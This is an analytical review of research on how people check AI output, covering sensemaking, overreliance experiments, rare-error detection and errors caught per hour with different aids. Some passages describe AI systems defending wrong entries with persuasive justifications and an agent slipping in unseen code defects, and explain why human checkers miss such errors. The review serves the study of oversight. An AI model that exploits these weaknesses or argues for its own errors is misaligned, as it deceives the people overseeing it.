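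Pirolli's project later tested aids to sensemaking, with mixed results. The aids were based on Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method in which an analyst lists hypotheses along one side of a grid and evidence along the other, then tries to disprove each hypothesis. In an earlier study of the paper version, everyone showed some confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but people using the method distorted the evidence less. People who used the grid on a computer did not consider more evidence or more hypotheses than people who filled it in by hand. In a version for groups, teams with mixed starting views showed less bias than teams that agreed from the start, but did no better than people working alone.

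The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman gave a different account in 2006. *Data-Frame Theory*, on Klein's website, describes sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. A frame is an explanatory structure that accounts for the data and guides the search for more. A doctor who suspects an infection asks about fever and recent travel, while one who suspects a drug reaction asks about new medicines. They collect different data from the same patient because the frame determines what counts as data.

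In Pirolli and Card's two-loop model, the analyst forms a schema about halfway through, after gathering evidence, whereas in Klein's model some frame is there from the beginning. *Iceberg Sensemaking* (2022) similarly argues that datasets rest on tacit schemas as well as explicit ones. On the two-loop model, a person checking an AI's summary could correct a poor schema by going back to the evidence file. But on Klein's account, if the AI's frame also governed what went into that file, the file may contain little that contradicts the frame.

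According to a reader's comment on Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, the theory holds that experts and novices alike build a frame, elaborate it, question it when enough data conflict with it, and sometimes replace it. If so, someone checking an unfamiliar subject already has the right procedure but probably lacks an alternative frame. An AI that gives her a plausible frame leaves her little reason to look for another.

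### Claims that no single passage can settle

Suppose an AI writes that 14 of the 21 printers share a certain part. A link to one manual would confirm the claim for one printer, but to confirm the count, a checker needs a passage for each of the 21, including the seven that supposedly lack the part. Sercombe and colleagues found that ChatGPT agreed with human reviewers on about 90% of items. If each of the 21 entries had an independent 90% chance of being right, all of them would be right only 11% of the time. A single error would make the exact count wrong, though two errors might cancel out, and the claim that "most printers" share the part could still be true after several errors.

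The seven printers without the part also take much more work to check than the other 14. A person can confirm that a part is present by reading one passage, but may have to search the whole manual to confirm that it is absent. Reports that something is missing are also where AI extraction seems to go wrong most often. ChatGPT's most common error in Sercombe and colleagues' study was to enter "not specified" when the paper did contain the information. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* also found that missed items were the most frequent error, though this was true of people working without AI as well. *What level of automation is "good enough"?* tested three other models on clinical trials and found that they too left out key information, though what they did extract was usually right.

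An omission from a written summary leaves the reader with nothing to click on, whereas a form at least shows an empty box. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary of 60 news articles, half about business and half about science. The summary dealt mostly with global infrastructure and largely ignored a group of 26 articles on dark matter and scramjet engines. A reader could follow every link in such a summary, find full support for each sentence, and never learn that a large part of the collection was missing.

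Xu and colleagues tested whether arranging the sources on a screen helps people notice such things. Each of their 18 participants used three layouts: a plain list, one that placed articles according to the part of the summary they related to, and one that placed similar articles close together. With each layout, participants answered ten questions about a summary of a different set of 60 articles.

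| Arrangement | Correct answers (of 10) | Minutes | Correct answers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 6.33 | 12.25 | 0.52 |
| By part of the summary | 8.61 | 8.24 | 1.04 |
| By similarity | 8.61 | 10.68 | 0.81 |

Arranging articles by their place in the summary doubled the rate of correct answers. But about 1.9 of the 2.28 extra correct answers came from four questions, which asked people to identify the topics in the collection, estimate how many articles covered a topic, and pick the articles most and least relevant to the summary. Neither alternative to the list was clearly better for finding a claim that no source supported. The study supports Pirolli and Card's idea that a display can make a large collection easier to survey, but gives little reason to expect better judgement of individual claims. It also can't show whether people do better without the AI's verdict, because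 all three arrangements showed the AI's verdicts and highlighted evidence.

### When the AI supplies the frame

Russell and colleagues considered what happens if someone supplies a representation at the start. *C*ᵣ falls to zero, and people can spend the time saved on something else, such as collecting more information. In the printer project, a supplied representation would have saved up to two months. An AI can now propose the columns of a table in seconds and can also fill them in.

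The saving has a drawback, because every representation leaves out some information, as Russell and Stefik point out. If an AI had supplied the first version of the printer form and filled it in perfectly, a person checking the entries against the manuals would have found every one correct, but the form would still have been useless for comparing how the printers worked. The Xerox team found the flaws in their forms by trying to use them and running into residue, meaning information that didn't fit. A checker who sees only the finished table never sees that information.

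Recent work on AI-assisted sensemaking has not tested how much this matters. *VisPile* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to group documents and validate evidence. Intelligence experts found its features useful, but its effects on sensemaking and trust have yet to be studied. *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026) compares analyses by language models with those of novice crowd workers, but does not test how people check the AI's work. Xu and colleagues varied the arrangement of the sources, but their participants always worked from the AI's summary and list of claims. An experiment on frames would have to give people the same documents with different AI-written outlines, then count what each group missed.

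Until someone runs that test, the printer case suggests checking an AI-made table cautiously, by reading a few sources in full and noting anything important that has no column. At the Xerox groups' pace of 190 pages a day, reading one printer's documentation would have taken less than two days if it had 300 pages and more than six working weeks if it had 6,000.

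## Why people accept AI answers without checking them

Checking a table against thousands of pages of manuals takes weeks, so people have a reason to skip it. But they also accept wrong AI answers that they could have corrected in seconds. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) explains this as a strategic choice. A person can do the task alone, verify the AI's answer, or accept it. The first two take effort. Accepting takes almost none, but the answer may be wrong. In this account, people weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each option, often without realising it, and pick whichever seems best overall.

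The account was meant to explain why, in most earlier experiments, people accepted wrong AI answers just as often when the answers came with explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading the explanation in those experiments was about as much work as doing the task. For instance, people judging the calories in a photographed meal got the AI's estimate for each ingredient, but to check those estimates they had to judge calories themselves. On this account, an explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than the alternatives.

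### Five studies with mazes

To test this, the researchers asked people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit. Its accuracy was usually 80%, about the same as that of people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path through the maze. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it closely would catch the error. The five studies had 731 participants in total, and some later studies reused data from earlier ones.

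Study 1 varied the size of the maze, from 10 × 10 squares to 50 × 50, and whether people saw a highlighted path. Without the path, people accepted far more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. 

The path made no difference in easy mazes and no clear difference in medium ones, but it reduced overreliance in hard ones.

Study 2 compared the highlighted path with written directions (such as "left, up, right"). People who got written directions accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the highlighted path, and did no better than people who got no explanation.

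Study 3 made the errors more obvious. For 16 people the path stopped at the wall the AI had crossed, and for another 15 it turned blue beyond that wall. Nobody in the blue group accepted a wrong answer, though the group was small.

Study 4 paid participants a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze.

| Study | Change | Drop in log-odds of accepting a wrong answer (95% interval) | Overreliance, if 50% before the change |
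|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy maze instead of medium, no path | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) | 2% |
| 1 | Path added, easy maze | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) | 46% |
| 1 | Path added, medium maze | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) | 29% |
| 1 | Path added, hard maze | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) | 15% |
| 2 | Path instead of written directions, medium maze | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) | 16% |
| 2 | Path instead of written directions, hard maze | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) | 16% |
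| 3 | Path that stops at the wall added, hard maze | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) | 3% |
| 4 | 50-cent bonus instead of 1 cent, hard maze | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) | 28% |
| 4 | Path added, hard maze | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) | 8% |

The estimates appear to be log-odds, since some of the intervals in Study 3 are too wide to be percentages. The last column converts them to percentages for someone who would otherwise accept half of the AI's wrong answers. These percentages are illustrations, not rates observed in the studies.

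Study 5 measured how much people valued the explanations. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving mazes with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving them with an explanation as well. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. In medium mazes, 19 credits were worth about two cents.

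Study 4 matters most for anyone who employs people to check AI answers. If an AI is wrong on one maze in five, a person who accepts every answer loses an average of 10 cents a maze at the higher bonus and 0.2 cents at the lower one. At the studies' usual pay of 20 cents a minute, people earn 10 cents in half a minute and 0.2 cents in less than a second. Yet raising the bonus fiftyfold seems to have reduced overreliance less than showing the path did.

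A maze is an unusually favourable case, because anyone can see a line cross a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried to test their ideas with questions about Wikipedia passages, highlighting the text behind the AI's answer, but they stopped both studies early because no large effect was appearing. They suspect that even the longer, five-paragraph passages were too easy, since many participants skimmed for key words. They may be right, but those studies were closer to fact-checking than the mazes were, and they provide no support for the account.

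### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. For a single decision, they think, it hardly matters whether the explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. They compare useful explanations to solutions of computer science problems such as colouring a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take an enormous search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection once. A highlighted path through a maze is just as easy to check.

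Highlighted text doesn't always let readers check an AI's answer. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the claim by reading that sentence. Fok and Weld contrast this with an AI that wrongly labels a film review positive and highlights the words that influenced the label. The review opens by praising the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words may look convincing, but the reader can't tell from them whether the label is right.

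Evidence can settle one question but not another. A path to an exit proves that a route exists, but not that this route is the shortest. Fok and Weld suggest that people would need to see the best path to every exit to verify that. The word "only" in the claim about Neptune creates the same difficulty. A proposed path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no valid path exists, just as a citation that fails to support a claim doesn't prove the claim false.

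As evidence, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and ask whether people with AI explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five tasks where the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In the other 24 tasks, people with explanations beat both in only three, and in those three they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

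This split is suspiciously neat, and the list is weaker evidence about explanations than it looks. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published. In two tasks with multiple-choice questions about long texts, they counted the interactive explanations as verifiable but not the fixed ones. Many of the 21 failures also involved predictions that no explanation could have settled, such as whether a defendant would reoffend.

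A yes-or-no classification also leaves out how much effort verification takes. The maze experiment counts as a success, even though the written directions contained everything needed to check the route and did not reduce overreliance. Fok and Weld acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree and that making verification easier may be enough. With that qualification, their argument largely agrees with the cost-benefit account.

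### Why the same kind of help can fail on hard decisions

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite result about difficulty. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it.

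Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a share *a* of them chose the most popular answer, the difficulty was

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8,

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the five answers are equally popular. They called a biography easy if *d* was below 0.25, meaning that more than 80% of people agreed, and hard if *d* was above 0.5, meaning that fewer than 60% did.

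On easy biographies, people who saw the highlights accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. On hard ones the benefit disappeared, and the highlights may have increased overreliance. The statistical support for this pattern is weak. The effect of highlights on agreement with the AI varied with difficulty (p = 0.039), but their effect on accuracy did not vary significantly. When Zhang and colleagues tested easy, medium and hard biographies separately, they found no significant differences between the two groups.

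Even if the finding holds, it need not contradict the maze studies. A hard maze has one answer that anyone can find with enough time and effort, whereas a hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one but plausibly fits more than one profession. The explanations also differ, because a highlighted path shows whether the AI's answer is right, while highlighted words show why the AI chose "surgeon". A reader who can't tell surgeons from physicians can't judge whether those words were good evidence. Both results would follow from Fok and Weld's argument. Because the experiments differ in both the task and the explanation, they can't show which difference matters more. A better test would give people ambiguous biographies along with something that settles the question, such as a page from the person's employer.

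One of Zhang and colleagues' results doesn't fit the cost-benefit account well. Even on the easiest biographies, people who saw the AI's wrong answer chose it more often than people who had no AI. They could have got these right with very little effort, so the difficulty of checking can't be the whole explanation.

### Anchoring, trust and attention

One alternative to the cost-benefit account is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls her own judgement towards it, even if she goes on to think about the question. She may also trust the AI more than it deserves, or mean to check its answer and then lose concentration. Trust partly fits the cost-benefit account, since someone who thinks an AI is rarely wrong will see little to gain from checking it. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting their results by not telling participants how accurate the AI was.

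*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* describes an experiment that changed only the apparent source of an error. Teachers reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the correct mark if the score was labelled as AI than if it was labelled as human. When it was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. Checking took the same effort under either label, so effort can't explain the gap. Beliefs about the AI's ability and responsibility accounted for more than half of the gap.

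Accepting an answer without checking it can be reasonable. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time working with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. She would be sensible to follow the AI whenever she is unsure, yet under the usual definition this is overreliance if the AI turns out to be wrong. They would prefer to judge her by whether she follows whichever of the two is more likely to be right. That standard works well for someone who just wants correct answers, but less well for an overseer, whose job is to find the cases where the AI is wrong.

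People's own accounts suggest that several of these explanations are true at once. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some deliberately checked less when little was at stake or the AI had been doing well, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Others noticed only afterwards that they had checked less. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

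Dissanayake and colleagues watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent, which sometimes introduced a defect that caused no visible failure. Participants often missed these defects but felt confident. Many had checked the code, but their checks were too general to expose the problem, or they misread the evidence they found. Trying harder or trusting the agent less would probably not have been enough for these participants, because they also needed to know what to test.

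### Making people think first

Designers have tried to counter overreliance with cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can accept an answer. An interface might make people wait before it shows the AI's explanation, or require them to make their own decision before they see the AI's advice. Accepting the AI's answer then saves them less effort.

Cognitive forcing has drawbacks. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which forcing made people less likely to accept wrong AI answers, but also less likely to accept right ones. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Fok and Weld write that forcing also takes extra time and mental effort.

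Deciding before seeing the AI's advice should help a good deal if anchoring were the main problem. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026). They had 48 physicians and final-year medical students classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's advice before answering, while the other half answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. They had all read that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

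All the advice in the last block was wrong, so participants' accuracy there shows how often they detected the AI's errors. It was 65% for those who saw the advice first and 52% for those who decided before seeing it. The second group's initial answers had not become less accurate, so some people must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves rather than the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned on their own that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly.

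In the last block, the researchers had also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, which may have confused people about more than the AI's advice. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice does seem to help in some settings. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites earlier work in which readers of medical images relied too heavily on computer-generated marks, especially when the marks appeared immediately instead of after the readers' own first decision.

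For many AI claims, people cannot realistically form their own answer before seeing the AI's. A person who could not judge the claim unaided would have only a guess to compare with the AI's answer, unless she did the research herself, which would remove much of the benefit of using the AI.

### Why rare errors get through

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first examined it in visual search in 2005. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, they found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

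Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading explanation for why people miss rare targets. It involves two thresholds: how much evidence a person needs before calling something a target, and how long they search before deciding there is no target. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence. Their ability to tell targets from other items, measured by d′, changes much less, so they usually raise fewer false alarms too. Attention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and, as the title indicates, attribute most misses to mind wandering.

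A simpler explanation, based on costs and benefits, is that people have less to gain from looking when there is less to find. If that were the only reason, paying people more for finding rare targets should solve the problem. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that uneven rewards helped people find rare targets, but that rarity affected performance more than reward did.

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested whether the effect extends to errors made by an AI. Participants looked for a perfect T among similar shapes while a simulated AI drew a box around any T it detected. The researchers varied the AI's accuracy from 50% to 95%. Even a poor AI helped when it was right, but people were less likely to notice its errors when its accuracy was very high. They also did much worse when the AI had missed a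 T than when it had boxed the wrong shape. People can check a box with one look, but they have to search the whole image to find a missed T, much as they have to go back through the sources to find what a summary left out.

When an AI is more reliable, people can also lose more accuracy by correcting it unnecessarily. In the heart-sound experiment, participants got 81% of the first block right, although the AI was right 90% of the time. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) describes a general tendency to underuse diagnostic aids. In its experiment, 127 people used an aid less efficiently as it became more useful.

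A better AI can still let fewer errors through overall, even when its checker misses a larger share of them. Suppose Wolfe's figures applied to a checker reading 1,000 AI claims. If 500 were wrong, she would miss 35. If ten were wrong, she would miss three, although each error would be more than four times as likely to get past her. The number she caught would fall much more sharply, from 465 to seven, for the same amount of reading. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that keeping people vigilant therefore becomes more expensive as AI improves, and that organisations may rationally choose to accept occasional failures or even to use less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

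Wolfe's figures could be too high for checking AI output, because people who do this often get no feedback on their answers. Caruso and colleagues review several experiments in which the effect weakened or vanished without feedback. The figures could also be too low, because the errors that remain in a better AI's output may well be subtler than the ones it no longer makes, whereas a rare T in a laboratory image is as visible as a common one.

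The effect is hard to counter. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. Only adding short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback increased detection of rare targets. The equivalent for AI claims would be to mix in batches with many known errors and tell checkers immediately which ones they missed. In Wolfe's experiments the bursts also increased false alarms, so checkers would probably reject more correct claims. They would also spend some of their time on claims whose answers were already known.

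## Source passages compared with AI explanations: accuracy, time and errors caught

A person checking an AI's answer can read the whole source, a few passages from it, or another AI's explanation of whether the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared all three and recorded time and accuracy.

The 162 participants, recruited online, checked tables of facts that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each table gave the location of a study, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each entry correct or incorrect. The AI had made no mistakes, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong entries and mixed these in until 30% of the entries were wrong. One wrong entry placed a study of the capercaillie, a large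 grouse, in Alberta instead of Scotland.

Only a third of the participants could open the full article, which they had as a searchable PDF. Another third saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the entry, according to a standard search formula. The rest saw an AI-written explanation.

| Aid | Seconds per judgement | Accuracy | Entries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% |
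| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% |

The explanation cut the time per judgement by almost half, and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). But people with the explanation accepted 86.5% of the entries, although only 70% were correct.

### Errors caught per hour

Accuracy and acceptance together show roughly how many errors each group caught. With *H* again for the error detection rate, *F* for the false rejection rate, and 30% of entries wrong,

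accuracy = 0.7(1 − *F*) + 0.3*H*

acceptance = 0.7(1 − *F*) + 0.3(1 − *H*).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.3(2*H* − 1). For the passages, this difference is 0.184, so *H* is about 81%. Substituting this into either line gives an *F* of about 16%. Multiplying *H* by 0.3 and by the number of judgements a person makes per hour gives the errors caught per hour.

| Aid | Error detection rate | False rejection rate | Errors caught per hour | Correct entries rejected per hour |
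|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 17 | 5 |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 26 | 12 |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 17 | 2 |

These are estimates from published averages, not results that Irons and colleagues reported. They report that people with the explanation were significantly worse at judging wrong entries than either of the other groups. They give no significance test comparing the passages with the full article, so the gap between 81% and 74% may be due to chance.

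The hourly figures have another weakness. The recorded times cover only correct judgements, so the time people spent on the errors they missed is unknown. If people with the explanation spent no time on their wrong judgements, their average would fall to about 20.5 seconds and they would catch 21 errors an hour. If people with passages spent twice as long on their wrong judgements as on their right ones, they would catch about 23. Passages would stay slightly ahead even if both were true.

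People catch 17 errors an hour with either the full article or the explanation, but they miss more errors with the explanation. In a batch of 100 table entries with 30 errors, people with the article would take 76 minutes and miss eight errors, while people with the explanation would take 42 minutes and miss 18. People with passages would take 55 minutes and miss six, but would also reject about 11 correct entries, compared with one for people with the explanation. Per hour of work, passages do more good than explanations if a missed error is at least about 1.1 times as harmful as a wrongly rejected entry.

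The estimated rates also give a sensitivity, d′, of about 2.0 for the article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanation. These values are close, so the groups seem to have differed mostly in how readily they rejected an entry. Telling people with explanations to be more suspicious still might not work, because of how the researchers produced the explanations.

### An advocate introduced as a checker

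The explaining AI, a fairly small open model, was instructed to justify every entry, right or wrong. For some wrong entries it instead explained why they were wrong, and Irons and colleagues kept those explanations. Participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain its verdict, so they had good reason to believe justifications that the AI had been told to write regardless of accuracy.

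Part of the 40% detection rate may therefore come from cases where the AI ignored its instructions and called an entry wrong, and people simply agreed. Being more suspicious would not help such people much, because they would not know which of the other entries to suspect. The rate would also probably be higher if people asked the AI for an honest opinion, since a good current model would notice that Alberta is not in Scotland. The experiment does measure fairly well what happens when the explaining AI defends an error, which is when an overseer is most needed.

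This fits the cost-benefit account of overreliance, since an explanation of this kind makes an answer easier to accept but no easier to check. People who had the explanation also put more trust in the AI that had filled in the table, rating it 5.4 on a scale of 1 to 7, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 among those without it. They did not trust the explanations themselves any more than other participants trusted the passages or the article.

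The results describe only people who looked at the evidence, because the researchers excluded any article for which a participant had not opened the PDF, or had opened the passages or explanations for fewer than four of the five entries. Many people checking an AI outside an experiment would not meet these criteria.

Passages also seem to work less well for lists and summaries than for simple entries. Irons and colleagues found that accuracy on simple entries, such as the location, was about the same with every aid. On lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.08). People with passages accepted fewer of these entries than people with the article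 did, perhaps because they rejected whatever three paragraphs could not confirm. If an entry correctly lists four threats but the passages mention only three, a careful reader will reject it. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, but the result is what one would expect for claims that no single passage can settle.

### An earlier study with longer passages

The results for source passages were less favourable in the experiment by Si and colleagues that included the claim about Neptune. Each of the 80 participants judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help. The AI, GPT-3.5, is now several generations old. It judged 78% of the claims correctly.

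| Aid | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| AI explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |
| AI arguments for both sides | not given | 73% | 56% | not given |
| Passages and explanation | not given | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

People given source passages never saw the AI's verdict. They did worse on the claims the AI got wrong because those claims were harder, and people with no help also did worse on them. People given the AI's explanation were slightly less accurate than the AI alone.

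When the explanation was wrong, people who read it were right 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who read the source passages. People with no evidence got 49% of the same claims right, so the wrong explanations lowered accuracy by 14 points, while the passages, ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, raised it by only five. For 18.5% of the claims, the passages lacked at least one sentence that a reader needed. ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same passages and was also less accurate when something was missing. A person and an AI working from the same incomplete evidence are therefore likely to get the same claims wrong.

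Counting errors caught per hour reverses the result of the CSIRO experiment and favours explanations. If the AI's verdicts are treated as the claims to be checked, 22% of them were wrong. People with explanations disagreed with about 4.6 wrong verdicts an hour, compared with 2.8 for people with passages. People with explanations also disagreed with fewer of the correct verdicts, 13% compared with 21%. To catch errors as fast, people with passages would have had to judge each claim in about 94 seconds, but they took 152.

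The most likely reason for the reversal is the amount of reading. Si and colleagues showed people nearly 1,900 words per claim, while the CSIRO participants had three paragraphs of a news article. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) gives some support for this. It compared evidence sentences that an AI had ranked, so that people could stop when they had seen enough, with sentences that an AI had only selected. With ranking, people read an average of 2.48 sentences instead of 3.85 and verified 94% of claims successfully instead of 74%. However, both groups read evidence, and the study did not compare it with explanations.

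Rejecting verdicts indiscriminately also raises the score on this measure, so someone who accepted or rejected each of ChatGPT's verdicts by coin toss would outscore everyone in this experiment. The measure is more informative in the CSIRO experiment, where people rejected far more of the wrong entries than of the right ones.

### Showing both sides, or everything

Si and colleagues tried two remedies for misleading explanations. In one, they showed people two arguments generated by ChatGPT side by side, one that the claim was true and one that it was false. This raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% where the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the ordinary explanation was right.

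One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranked third in baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. ChatGPT repeated that ranking when arguing for the claim, but correctly said he ranked fifth when arguing against it. It cited Wikipedia both times. A reader who doesn't know baseball can't tell which argument is right without checking Wikipedia. In their comments, people mostly said they chose the more convincing argument. Some found the choice easier because ChatGPT reached the same conclusion in both arguments, despite being told to argue each side.

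The other remedy was to show the passages and the explanation together. People took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with passages alone, so they were evidently reading the passages. When the explanation was wrong, they got 43% of claims right, compared with 54% for people who had just the passages. With 16 people in each group, the difference could be chance. Still, the result gives no reason to think that adding an explanation to the evidence helps people catch errors, and hiding the AI's assessment may work better. Google DeepMind has since tested this with its own raters.

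### Why average accuracy favours not checking

The split figures make it possible to estimate how each aid would perform with a better or worse AI. If the AI is right on a share *p* of claims, average accuracy is

0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) with explanations, and

0.79*p* + 0.54(1 − *p*) with passages.

People do equally well with passages and explanations when *p* is 0.19/0.27, or about 70%. They do better with passages below that and with explanations above it. The AI in the experiment was right 78% of the time, so people did slightly better with explanations.

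| AI is right | With explanations | With passages | Accepting every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 69% | 60% |
| 70% | 71% | 72% | 70% |
| 80% | 77% | 74% | 80% |
| 95% | 84% | 78% | 95% |

Once the AI is right more than about 73% of the time, accepting every verdict is more accurate than checking with either source passages or explanations. Explanations are the most accurate option only when the AI is right between 70% and 73% of the time.

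The split figures would not hold exactly for a different AI. People with passages did not see the AI's verdict, so on the same claims they would still get about 73% right, however good the AI became. Explanations would therefore overtake passages at 73% rather than 70%. A better AI might also make people more willing to accept its explanations, including wrong ones. These changes would alter the details of the table, but blind acceptance would still have the advantage when the AI is right 95% of the time.

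As in the earlier batch of 100 claims, average accuracy is the wrong measure for an overseer because it credits her with everything the AI already got right. If 50 of 1,000 verdicts were wrong, the split figures imply that people with explanations would catch 17 or 18 of the errors in about 17 hours, and people with passages would catch 27 in about 42 hours. Both groups would still have lower average accuracy than someone who accepted every verdict, because they would also reject correct ones, about 124 with explanations and 200 with passages.

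Even if the checkers' time didn't count, checking with explanations would be worthwhile only if a missed error did more than about seven times as much harm as a wrongly rejected verdict. Passages would be the better choice only if a missed error did more than about eight times as much harm. In both groups, only about one rejection in eight would be right, so it would make sense to have someone else look more closely at a rejected verdict before discarding it. This would take fewer resources than discarding the verdict outright and reduce the harm of a wrong rejection.

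### Links that most people do not open

Chatbots usually link to whole web pages, which takes less preparation than finding the right three paragraphs. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested such links with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each person answered eight factual questions with help from an AI, not knowing that half its answers were wrong. The AI's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

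| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 33% | 0.97 |
| Explanation | 17% | 22% | 1.07 |
| Links | 32% | 27% | 1.32 |
| Explanation and links | 23% | 20% | 1.37 |

The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its correct ones. Without links, people rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. With links, they did slightly better. Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. These figures work out to about seven errors caught per hour with links alone and about five with an explanation alone. A bare answer does nearly as well as links because it takes so little time to read.

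The benefit of links was small partly because 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. People rejected 37% of wrong answers when they opened a link, compared with 24% when they didn't, but they took about twice as long. People chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful. Even after opening a link, they accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although Kim and colleagues found the linked pages relevant and generally accurate. The CSIRO participants caught far more errors with three paragraphs, but their questions were about one short article and were not chosen to be counterintuitive.

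Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, the AI said yes, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People rejected 30% of the answers that came with self-contradictory explanations and 17% of those that came with consistent wrong ones. The researchers did not control which questions had contradictions, so the questions themselves may account for some of the difference. The study by Si and colleagues also suggests that contradictions help people spot errors, since self-contradiction was the most common reason people gave for rejecting a wrong explanation. This help depends on the AI making clumsy mistakes, so it is likely to weaken as models improve.

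Explanations don't always save time either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions with and without explanations. Explanations made people rely more on the AI, mostly when it was wrong, and left their accuracy about the same. People took much longer to respond to the most persuasive explanations, even though timing began only once the full text was on screen.

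### When people see only the AI's answer

The largest difference in accuracy comes from *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), in which 90 people compared pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. Some used a conventional search engine, which gave them links and no AI answer. Others used a search tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered directly and cited nothing. People took an average of 1.6 minutes per comparison with the AI tool and 3.4 minutes with the search engine. On four easy comparisons, both groups were right more than 90% of the time.

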